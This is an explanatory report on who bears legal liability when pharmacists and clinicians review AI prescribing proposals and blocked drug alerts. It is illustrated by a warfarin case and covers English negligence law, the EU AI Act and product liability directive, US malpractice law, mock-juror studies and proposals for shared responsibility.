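English courts judge clinicians by the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. A clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would have supported the decision. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis.

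The test gives the pharmacist in the warfarin case considerable discretion. If the woman's INR was in range, many experts would support giving the antibiotic with close monitoring. Another expert might have preferred pentamidine, but that would not make the pharmacist negligent. If the INR was far above target and there was blood in the stool, the pharmacist would struggle to find a responsible expert to defend lifting the block.

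A clinician could not defend her decision just by showing that her peers often make the same one. Edrees and colleagues found that clinicians habitually override alerts about even the most dangerous drug combinations, and this habit would probably fail the Bolitho test.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the best guide to how these rules apply to AI. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. The Taskforce, chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, published the statement on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). It does not bind any court, but judges are likely to take it seriously.

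The law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to clinical negligence and concludes that the Bolam test will remain central. A court would ask experts what a reasonable professional would have done in that task and situation. Clinicians risk liability if they do not understand the tool well enough or do not properly oversee its output. The pharmacist should therefore know that the warfarin rule checks only two drug names. If the hospital never told her, it may be more at fault than she is.

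A clinician can also rely on an AI system reasonably and still be wrong. Clyde & Co expect defendants to argue that the clinician did not breach their duty in that case, so the claim against them should fail. The patient would then have to claim against the company that developed or supplied the tool.

Not using AI can be negligent too. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who has no logical reason for not using an available system that is good at finding tumors. By the same reasoning, a hospital that switches off a useful drug check could be negligent. The hospital would be in a stronger position if it had first audited the check and found that nearly all its alerts were wrong.

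### The NHS trust and its suppliers

Most patients would sue the NHS trust, the body that runs the hospital, rather than the pharmacist. The trust can be vicariously liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. It can also be liable for breaching a duty that it owes patients directly and cannot pass to anyone else.

The second duty matters most when a supplier causes the harm. In *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), Mandagere describes the Taskforce's example of a trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide.

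In English law, a duty of this kind is normally a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes care. It does not guarantee a good result, so a patient would still have to show that someone, such as the pharmacist, the trust or the developer, failed to take reasonable care. If the tool failed in a way that nobody could reasonably have predicted or caught, the patient may have no negligence claim against anyone.

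NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the health service in England. According to its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, its indemnity schemes cover care that involves AI on the usual terms. They also cover staff who use AI that the trust has not approved, provided they are treating NHS patients as part of their job. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence after a willful departure from the trust's processes.

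NHS Resolution expects claims against the treating organization to be far more common than claims against developers. A trust that pays can try to recover the money from the supplier under its contract or under a 1978 law that lets defendants share the cost of a claim. Whether it succeeds depends heavily on what it negotiated. Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *AI in UK Healthcare* warns that NHS contracts are often unclear about who bears the cost of harm or of a model whose performance declines, which leaves the risk with trusts and clinicians.

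A developer can owe a duty directly to the patient. In the Taskforce's example, the developer of a scan-reading tool may be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the tool probably made errors that radiologists would find hard to detect and that would cause harm. A developer of a prescribing assistant could also be liable if it knew that the assistant omitted drug interactions while giving convincing reasons for its proposals. But Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict.

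Product liability law in England is little help to the patient. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products, but Clyde & Co think that software on its own does not fit comfortably within the Act's definition of a product. A scanner with built-in AI might be more likely to count than a chatbot. The prescribing assistant and the warfarin rule are pure software, so the patient would probably have to prove negligence. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, is reviewing the definition.

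### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide high-risk AI systems and organizations that deploy them. Regulators can fine those that break the rules. The Act does not give patients a right to compensation, but a patient may be able to use a breach as evidence in a claim under national law.

Most AI software for clinical decision support will be high-risk under the Act. As Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, and most such software needs that assessment. The prescribing assistant would probably qualify. The warfarin rule might not, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce an output, and a rule that matches two drug names does not obviously infer anything. A hospital could then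 have duties under the Act for overseeing the AI's proposal but none for the rule that blocks it.

The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system safely. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in the design and the workplace. The earlier experiment in which ChatGPT's errors misled even physicians trained in AI suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

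The hospital's own duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system and, if it appears to present a risk, tell the provider and the regulator and stop using it
- report serious incidents immediately
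- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

"Authority" and "support" are the hardest requirements to meet for a hospital that reviews blocked AI recommendations. A pharmacist lacks real authority if they are afraid to refuse a senior doctor, and lacks enough support if they have to review hundreds of false blocks during a night shift.

These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed them. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act have an earlier date, 2 December 2027. They include emergency triage, so a hospital may have to meet both dates. Some recent guidance was written before the change and is out of date. For example, *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2026 as the deadline. It also cites a survey in which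 only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

A system already in use before the new date is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. But if it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Public hospitals should check whether their national law treats them as public authorities. Every deployer already has a weaker duty to take measures to help staff learn about AI.

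### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it much easier to claim compensation from a software company. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date. Older rules still govern earlier products, so for some years two hospitals with similar software could be under different rules.

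Many countries will probably miss the deadline for implementing the directive. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, so a patient in Belfast could have a product claim over software when a patient in London would not.

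Under the directive, software is a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. A drug check that lets through a dangerous combination it was supposed to catch could therefore be defective. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with the product, which matters when one company's check examines another company's AI.

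Patients still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not disclose that evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. From August 2028, a provider whose system lacks the oversight features in Article 14 could face this presumption.

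A further presumption applies in technically complex cases if the patient would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, but can show that it is likely. According to DataGuidance, a patient suing over an AI system can show excessive difficulty without explaining how the system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes a patient by blaming the reviewer or through a contract with the hospital. Suppose a defective check lets through a dangerous order, a pharmacist carelessly misses it too, and the patient loses €300,000 as a result. The patient can claim the full amount from the check's manufacturer, which may then be able to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

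A hospital that writes its own AI check or drug rules may itself be a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. It is less clear whether a public hospital does this in the course of a "commercial activity," as the directive requires. A hospital may also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a supplier's software and puts it back into service. Changing a flag to a hard stop through a setting the supplier provides probably isn't a substantial modification, because the supplier would have foreseen it, but rewriting the rule's logic could be.

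The supplier remains responsible for updates under its control. The Seoul hospital described earlier receives new drug rules every week. Under the EU directive, a supplier that sent out a faulty update could not escape liability by showing that the original software was safe.

The directive does not cover negligence by hospitals or clinicians, which is still governed by each country's law. The Commission proposed a second directive to help people with fault-based claims about AI, but later withdrew it.

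### Malpractice, hospital and product claims in the United States

American malpractice law varies by state, but a doctor who followed the standard of care is usually not liable, whatever the software recommended. A doctor who followed AI advice that fell outside the standard can be liable if the patient is harmed. This gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. The same rule favors prescribing the antibiotic in the warfarin case, since it is the national guideline's preferred treatment, though following the guideline would not excuse a failure to monitor the INR.

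A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, who usually include nurses and pharmacists. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so a patient suing the hospital over a doctor's negligence may have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own. In the warfarin case, the hospital could be liable for the pharmacist's decision to lift the block but dispute liability for the ward doctor who signed the order.

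Patients can also sue a hospital for its own carelessness, for example in choosing or checking a tool. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a badly designed product that a doctor had selected. It left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the product's safety. The law is similarly unclear on how far a hospital must test an AI system it cannot inspect.

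Product liability claims against software companies have been difficult because courts have tended to treat clinical software as a service that supports a doctor's decision. Federal approval can also block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred state-law claims about the safety of a device that had passed the most rigorous federal review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed such claims for a device cleared as equivalent to an existing one. Nearly all medical AI devices have been cleared this second way, so their makers cannot rely on *Riegel*.

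Under a 2016 federal law, decision-support software is not legally a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work with a patient's medical information or general medical knowledge, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

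The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. For the last condition, it expects the software or its labeling to explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. The clinician should also be able to see the relevant facts about the patient and which of them are missing. The FDA doubts that a clinician can review a recommendation independently when time is very short.

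The warfarin rule would easily satisfy that condition, because a pharmacist can see exactly why it fired. The prescribing assistant is a harder case because its language model may not produce a reliable explanation of how it reached a proposal, and the woman's treatment is urgent. A link to the test results and the guideline, as on the sample screen, would help the pharmacist review the proposal but would not settle whether the assistant is exempt. An exemption also does not determine who is liable. It means only that the FDA has not reviewed the software, which gives the hospital more reason to test it.

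Some state laws specify who must make a decision. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician, or another qualified professional competent in the clinical issues, to decide whether a health insurer may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool may not make that decision. The law applies to insurers, so it does not cover who may lift a hospital's drug block. A Texas law closer to bedside care lets clinicians use AI for diagnosis only if they review the records the AI creates.

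### Court decisions about software warnings

Neither Mandagere nor Clyde & Co cites an English case about a clinician who ignored or overrode a software warning. The closest decisions are American and concern pharmacies and simple drug checks.

In *Baker v. Arbor Drugs* (1996), a customer who took an antidepressant received a decongestant that interacts dangerously with it, and later had a stroke. The pharmacy's software had detected the interaction, but staff overrode the warning. The pharmacy had advertised that its computer system protected customers from such interactions. A Michigan appeals court held that the pharmacy had therefore taken on a duty to use the system with reasonable care.

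In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacy had a customer's drug allergies on file but filled a prescription for a painkiller that was unsafe for her. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with that knowledge had to warn either the customer or her doctor.

Both decisions allowed the customer's claim to continue but did not decide how much to award. They suggest a warning can increase liability because it shows the organization knew about a danger. They are weaker guides to hospital review, where a pharmacist examines the case and may have good reasons to lift the block. Neither court had to consider a system that produces hundreds of false warnings.

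### The four results in the warfarin case

The table applies negligence and product liability to the four possible results of a review. It assumes the patient was harmed, since there is normally no claim without an injury. Entries for "the hospital" include its liability for employees, and "product liability" applies only where the law treats the software as a product.

| Result | Whom the patient could sue, and on what ground | What the patient must prove |
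|---|---|---|
| **The block was right and the pharmacist upheld it** | Usually nobody over the block. The hospital, in negligence, if the replacement treatment was careless or late | Reasonable staff would have chosen or given the replacement differently, and this would have prevented the injury |
| **The block was right and the pharmacist lifted it** | The hospital, and possibly the pharmacist and ward doctor, in negligence. The assistant's maker, in negligence or product liability | Lifting the block or signing the order fell below the standard of care and caused the bleeding. Against the maker: carelessness or a defect led to the dangerous proposal |
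| **The block was false and the pharmacist upheld it** | The hospital, and possibly the pharmacist, in negligence. The rule's maker, in negligence or product liability | A reasonable pharmacist would have lifted the block, and earlier treatment would have prevented the injury. Against the maker: the rule was careless or defective |
| **The block was false and the pharmacist lifted it** | The hospital, in negligence, if the review took too long or nobody monitored the INR. Otherwise probably nobody | The delay or missing test fell below the standard of care and caused the injury |

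The ward doctor can be liable in any row. If the pharmacist wrongly upholds the block, the doctor could be liable because a reasonable doctor might have called the on-call senior or started another treatment. If the pharmacist lifts the block on condition that the patient has daily INR tests, the doctor who signs the order could be negligent for not arranging them.

The hospital can also be liable for how it set up the review. It chose a hard stop for two drugs that some patients need together, and it decided who would be on call. If the software sent the case to a pharmacist who had gone home, the patient could argue that the hospital was negligent in setting up the system, even though no individual made a bad decision.

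Causation may be the hardest part for the patient. In England, the patient must usually show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In a study that Vega and colleagues report, the odds of admission for gastrointestinal bleeding were about 2.5 times higher on days six to ten after starting the antibiotic. If so, about 60% of the bleeding admissions in that period were due to the antibiotic:

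(2.5 − 1) / 2.5 = 0.6

In the first five days the odds were only about 1.5 times higher, so the share is about 33%. On these figures alone, a patient who bled on day eight would prove causation, but one who bled on day three would not. A court would also look at evidence about the individual patient. A sharp rise in her INR after the first dose would strengthen her case, while a very high INR beforehand might suggest she would have bled anyway.

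A similar problem can defeat a claim about a false block. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients like the woman with pneumonia die if treatment starts that evening, and 30 die if it starts the next day. The delay causes only a third of the 30 deaths, so each family would probably fail to prove that it caused their relative's death, even if upholding the block was clearly negligent. English courts do not generally compensate patients for losing a chance of a better medical outcome, though some American states do.

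The rules are sometimes more flexible. Clyde & Co report that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why a patient could not rely on "material contribution to damage" in an AI case, where a defendant can be liable for contributing significantly to an injury that also had other causes. Mandagere adds that courts might relax the test if an AI system's opacity makes it scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened. Relaxing the test seems less likely to help in the warfarin case, where the uncertainty comes mostly from the disease and the drugs.

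### Records as evidence

A court has to judge what the pharmacist knew when she decided, and the record of the review shows this. NHS Resolution advises organizations to record how clinicians considered an AI system's output and why they followed or rejected it, and to know which version was in use. It also recommends keeping evidence of staff training and of how the organization monitored the system. Clyde & Co recommend that clinicians who consult a chatbot also record the question they asked and how they applied the answer to the patient.

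A missing record can count against the person who should have kept it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had not measured noise levels, so a worker with hearing loss could not prove how loud his workplace had been. The Court of Appeal held that if a defendant's breach of duty caused the gap in evidence, judges should view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce would apply this principle to a professional who should have recorded their decision on whether an AI output was reliable. If the hospital cannot show which INR the pharmacist saw, a court might accept the patient's account that the INR was already too high.

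Experts can sometimes reconstruct a missing recommendation by running the software again. This works well for a fixed rule if the hospital has kept the right version. It is less reliable for a language model, so a hospital that saved only the inputs may never be able to prove what the assistant proposed.

The AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs for six months, which is far shorter than the time patients have to sue. Patients in England usually have three years to bring a negligence claim, counted from when they knew, or should have known, that they had a significant injury that might be due to their care. Patients claiming under the EU's product liability directive also have three years, normally with a limit of ten years after the product reached the market. A hospital should keep the basic record of each review for at least as long as the patient can sue.

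Detailed records can also help the patient. A log might show that the pharmacist opened the case for six seconds, never looked at the INR and entered "x" as her reason. If the hospital's own audit found that pharmacists lifted 40% of correct blocks and nobody acted, a patient could argue that the hospital knew its review was unsafe. Some American states keep certain quality reviews out of court, but the patient's ordinary medical record usually isn't protected.

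The reason a clinician gives for an override can be especially important. "INR 2.8, no bleeding, daily tests ordered" would support the pharmacist's decision if true. "Will monitor INR," with no test ordered, would show that the clinician recognized the danger and did nothing about it.

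## Who should bear responsibility, and how to settle it in advance

In England, the hospital usually pays when a careless review harms a patient, but the patient normally must first show that someone, such as the pharmacist, fell below the standard of care. Critics say this puts too much responsibility on the last person to handle the decision. They disagree about whether more of it should fall on the hospital, the software's maker, or a fund that pays regardless of fault.

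### The case for holding the clinician responsible

The clinician is the only person in the process who can find out about the particular patient. The developer knows nothing about the woman with pneumonia, and the managers who made the warfarin rule a hard stop are not on duty. The pharmacist can phone the ward, check the INR and say no. Knowing that she will have to answer for the decision gives her a reason to do this carefully, and a patient who is harmed knows whose decision to question.

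*Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion by Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences, the Spanish Bioethics Committee and the Italian Committee for Bioethics, describes a September 2025 Italian law that reserves the final decision for the healthcare professional. The professional keeps ultimate responsibility even if the AI works with some autonomy. KevinMD's *AI governance in health care* (2026), an opinion piece by someone who has built and deployed clinical AI, similarly argues that liability and professional duty never transfer to software, so a product that makes clinicians feel less responsible only hides the risk.

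But the pharmacist in the warfarin case has not met the patient either. She can refuse the order, but she can't correct the rule or bring in a second pharmacist. The threat of blame may make her read more carefully, but it won't help her notice that the laboratory results stopped updating an hour ago. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that holding physicians ultimately responsible poorly reflects how modern medicine works, and that a growing body of research shows clinicians are badly prepared for that responsibility.

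Blame could also make the pharmacist's decisions worse. If she lifts a block and the patient bleeds, the case against her is obvious, but if she upholds a false block and the patient dies, the death may look like the result of pneumonia. A pharmacist who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to uphold too many blocks.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare clinicians in this position to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. A clinician who becomes a "liability sink" takes the legal blame for an AI system's advice despite having little control over it. They see the same problem with Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions gave up control less than a second before impact. The driver had no time to react, but would probably still be liable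 in a country such as the UK, where liability for road accidents depends on fault.

Clinicians get the blame partly because they are easier to sue. A patient who sues the software's maker has to find and prove a defect in a system that even experts struggle to inspect. Suing a clinician takes less evidence, and the clinician's employer can afford to pay.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from thyroid care. A doctor examining a patient by ultrasound thinks a lump is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Following the tool could lead to unnecessary and harmful treatment. Rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool was right. The paper argues that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time.

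Nobody knows how often clinicians will take the blame in this way. Lawton and colleagues base their argument on the law, not on a count of claims. Medical Protection, a member-owned body that defends doctors, accepts in its policy paper *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) that the number and type of claims may not become clear for years. English law protects a clinician who reasonably relied on software, and the employer usually pays the compensation.

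Beyond the financial burden, clinicians involved in a patient's injury can develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, as Lawton and colleagues point out. Learning from the mistake often helps them, but learning is difficult if nobody can explain why the AI gave its advice.

Their proposed remedy is AI that offers predictions instead of recommendations, but someone reviewing a blocked recommendation has to accept or refuse a specific proposal.

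### What mock jurors decided

Experiments with mock jurors support the fear that rejecting an AI warning is legally risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. The radiologist missed a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality in the other, where the patient died after late treatment.

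The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had either found or missed the abnormality, and participants either did or did not learn its error rate. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
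| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The AI's warning hurt the radiologist's defense more than its agreement helped. Compared with no AI, support for the patient was more than 15 percentage points higher when the AI found the bleed and about 6 points lower when the AI also missed it. The 6-point difference could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

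The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI marked as normal that contained an abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right. He says those who learned otherwise were more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. In the warfarin case, a jury may find it easier to understand why a pharmacist lifted a block if the hospital's audit shows that three quarters of the rule's blocks are false.

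Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 participants by the same research group. In the scenario, the AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Depending on the version, the radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI's warning, or twice, before and after it.

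Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. These figures make the first group about 40% more likely to side with the patient, not "almost 50% more likely" as the university says. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point difference is about 11 to 33 points.

The experiment can't show what caused the difference, because the radiologist who formed an independent opinion also spent more effort on the scan. If participants were rewarding the effort, two readings after the warning might have worked just as well. This matters for the sample screen, where the pharmacist gives an independent first answer but doesn't have to do two full reviews.

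Neither experiment can predict the result of a real trial. Participants read a short account, while real jurors hear expert witnesses, lawyers for both sides and the judge's instructions, and then deliberate. They may also have to decide whether the mistake caused the injury. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, and in England a judge normally decides the rest without a jury.

The share of individuals who side with a patient also differs from the chance that the patient wins. If 75% of the public favored the patient, about 95% of randomly chosen 12-person juries would start with a majority for the patient. At 53%, only 47% would, and another 22% would start evenly split. Discussion would then change some votes, so reading the scan twice could change the share of verdicts for the patient by much more or much less than the 22-point difference between 75% and 53%.

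The radiologist was also wrong in every version. Neither experiment tested a doctor who followed a false alarm and put the patient through a needless procedure, so the results cover only the legal risk of rejecting a correct AI warning. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, worries that doctors will avoid disagreeing with AI and that patients will face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

### Making the hospital pay first

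The hospital controls much of what makes a review work, including the choice of software and the number of cases one pharmacist handles at night. In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarized in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human oversight to a cursory approval. They would move liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy AI, and give community-owned bodies the power to suspend harmful systems.

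The three ethics councils describe a form of institutional liability in which the hospital would be liable by default, possibly without proof of fault, when an injury depended on how its AI functioned. It could then recover money from the manufacturer, and from the clinician only for gross negligence or willful misconduct. The patient could sue one organization without first working out which program had failed.

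The councils also discuss a "reliance model," which would protect clinicians who rely on trustworthy AI, but they warn that it could encourage overreliance. The model would also give the pharmacist in the warfarin case little protection or guidance. The assistant proposes the antibiotic and the rule blocks it, so whatever she decides, she relies on one program and rejects the other.

Their suggestion about explanations is more useful to her. They think a clinician could be held responsible for missing an error in an AI system's reasoning if the system explains it well enough to check, as with a colleague's opinion. That seems fair, but only if the clinician also has the original record and time to check the explanation against it, because an explanation can be consistent and still leave out a symptom, as AMIE's did.

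Making hospitals pay first has drawbacks. A hospital may have to compensate patients for a defect it could not have found. A large hospital group could afford this, but a small clinic might abandon a tool that does more good than harm. Hospitals might also protect themselves by turning more flags into hard stops.

Applying liability without fault only to AI could discourage useful software in another way. A hospital would pay automatically if a review with AI failed, while a patient injured by the same mistake from a doctor working without AI would still have to prove negligence. The hospital could then save money by switching off an AI check that prevents injuries. A fairer rule would treat the same injury the same way, whether or not the hospital had used AI.

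### Making the manufacturer pay

Medical Protection wants the UK to make manufacturers of AI systems strictly liable for defects, because a manufacturer can correct a fault for every patient at once, while a clinician can only catch it one patient at a time. Under this reform, modelled on the EU's new product liability directive, AI systems would be treated as products and patients would not have to prove carelessness. Medical Protection has an interest in the reform, because claims against manufacturers would reduce the cost of defending its members.

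In one example, a 69-year-old woman who takes warfarin has recently had diarrhea and vomiting. An AI dosing tool wrongly recommends a higher dose, and her family doctor agrees. A week later, she needs surgery and intensive care for bleeding in her gut. Medical Protection fears that the doctor could bear all the liability under current UK law. It accepts that the doctor remains responsible for the prescription, but thinks the manufacturer should share the liability.

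Strict liability would still require proof of a defect, which is difficult when a tool that works as intended still makes some mistakes. In Medical Protection's other example, an AI system and then a radiologist miss signs of lung cancer on an X-ray. Suppose the manufacturer promised that the system would find 95 of every 100 such cancers, and it does. The five patients it misses may suffer badly, but the product has performed as promised.

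The three ethics councils suggest that "defect" should include failing to reach the expected accuracy. Suppose a maker promises that its system will find 95 of 100 cancers, but it finds only 80. A system with the promised accuracy would have found 15 of the 20 missed cancers, so each missed patient could argue that the shortfall probably caused the miss. But if the system finds 92, the shortfall accounts for only three of the eight misses. No individual patient could then show that it was the probable cause, even though the system is less accurate than its maker promised.

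Strict liability could also lead to more false blocks. Patients often struggle to prove that a delayed treatment caused their injury, while harm from a dangerous drug that gets through is easier to trace. A manufacturer facing more claims over missed dangers than over delays would have a reason to block too much. Regulators or hospitals would need to set a limit on false blocks too, so that manufacturers couldn't reduce their own risk by sending reviewers more work.

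Medical Protection argues that clear liability has raised safety standards in medicine, aviation and medical devices, but it cites no evidence for this. Comparing EU countries with Britain may show whether the new directive makes clinical software safer, but this will take years because the directive covers only newer products and injured patients rarely sue at once.

### Sharing the cost through a fund

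A compensation fund would pay patients without anyone having to decide who was at fault. The three ethics councils describe a version discussed by the World Health Organization, in which developers pay into a fund or buy insurance. It would be most useful when several complex systems interact and nobody could reasonably have prevented the injury. Lawton and colleagues mention a related proposal by Smith and Fotheringham, in which clinicians and software companies would pool the risk through insurance.

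A fund could also handle uncertain causation better than a court. In the earlier example of delayed pneumonia treatment, all 30 bereaved families would probably lose in an English court, because the delay caused only a third of the deaths. A fund could pay each family a third of the full amount, which would cost as much as paying ten families in full.

A fund may do little to prevent injuries. If every developer pays the same, careful developers subsidize careless ones. The fund could charge developers more if their products cause more claims, but then it would have to investigate which product caused each injury. It would also need to define an AI injury. A patient harmed by a false block from the warfarin rule might get nothing, because matching two drug names may not count as AI.

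In an older answer published by Parallel Parliament, the UK government said it had no plans for a permanent redress agency for people harmed by medicines and medical devices. It preferred to create separate schemes for particular problems.

### What the UK's National Commission recommended

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. The *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that commissioners agreed that unclear liability was a significant barrier to using AI in healthcare. According to Patient Safety Learning, respondents to the Commission's call for evidence also showed strong consensus that accountability should not rest with one person or institution.

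The Commission published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the Commission's proposed "shared-responsibility model," which gives manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a provider should set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. The Commission says this could prevent frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities."

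The Commission recommended that the Department of Health and Social Care bring together healthcare organizations from across the UK. As AI spreads, they should work to ensure that injured patients can get redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard. The recommendation does not specify who should pay.

Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a liability sink and that they should not be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage. But it was disappointed that the Commission did not specifically recommend updating product liability law. That leaves the Law Commission to address the main legal gap, and Medical Protection expected it to consult on reform in the second half of 2026.

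On 6 October, the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out first steps for each in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) says the recommendations could clarify professionals' responsibilities and strengthen training. Acceptance does not itself change whom a patient can sue. The recommendation on contracts is the most useful for now, because hospitals and suppliers can act on it without a new law.

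### Writing the responsibilities down

Medical Protection's principle that those best able to control a risk should be responsible for it is a sensible starting point. It supports having the hospital compensate the patient first and then recover the cost of software faults from the supplier. The pharmacist would still have to explain her decision and answer for anything she could reasonably have checked. The principle is less helpful when two parties could have prevented the same injury, as when the supplier could have added an INR condition to the warfarin rule and the hospital could have asked for one. A contract should specify which of them has to act.

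A badly written contract can leave the hospital with nearly all the cost of an injury. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026) reports the Medical Protection Society's warning that AI suppliers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform. Suppose a faulty update causes an injury that costs £2 million, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fee of £200,000. The hospital would recover only a tenth of the cost, even if the supplier was entirely to blame. A hospital should negotiate a much higher limit for injuries to patients.

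The supplier also needs enough insurance to keep its promise. One faulty update can injure patients at many hospitals. If the supplier owes 20 patients £500,000 each and its policy pays at most £5 million a year, the insurance covers only half of the £10 million. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, but a patient may sue years after the injury. The hospital should check that the policy covers injuries caused by software, and require the supplier to keep suitable cover after the contract ends.

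Reviewers' insurance also needs checking. NHS Resolution published its guidance on indemnity for AI alongside the Commission's report, but its schemes don't cover every private or independent clinician. A reviewer should have written confirmation that she is covered for both lifting and upholding blocks, including when she disagrees with the software.

The table proposes duties for the warfarin case. For hospital employees, the "contract" is usually a job description or a written hospital policy.

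| Who | Duties | Contract terms | Insurance | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer of the prescribing assistant** | Test the assistant, disclose known errors and correct dangerous faults | Share error rates; give notice of updates; keep the previous version available; pay for injuries caused by its faults | Cover for injuries caused by software, large enough for several hospitals and lasting as long as patients can sue | Show hospital staff real examples of the assistant's mistakes |
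| **Owner of the warfarin rule** | Keep the rule accurate and reduce its false blocks | Name the person responsible; set deadlines for corrections; allow the hospital to switch the rule off | The same cover as the developer if a supplier owns the rule; the hospital's cover if an employee does | Practice testing cases where the rule should fire, stay silent or report missing data |
| **Hospital** | Choose which rules are hard stops, provide enough reviewers, audit decisions and compensate patients first | Secure access to logs, the right to stop using the software and the right to recover costs from suppliers | Cover for employees' decisions, failures in the review process and any software the hospital writes or changes | Rehearse switching off a faulty system and finding the patients affected |
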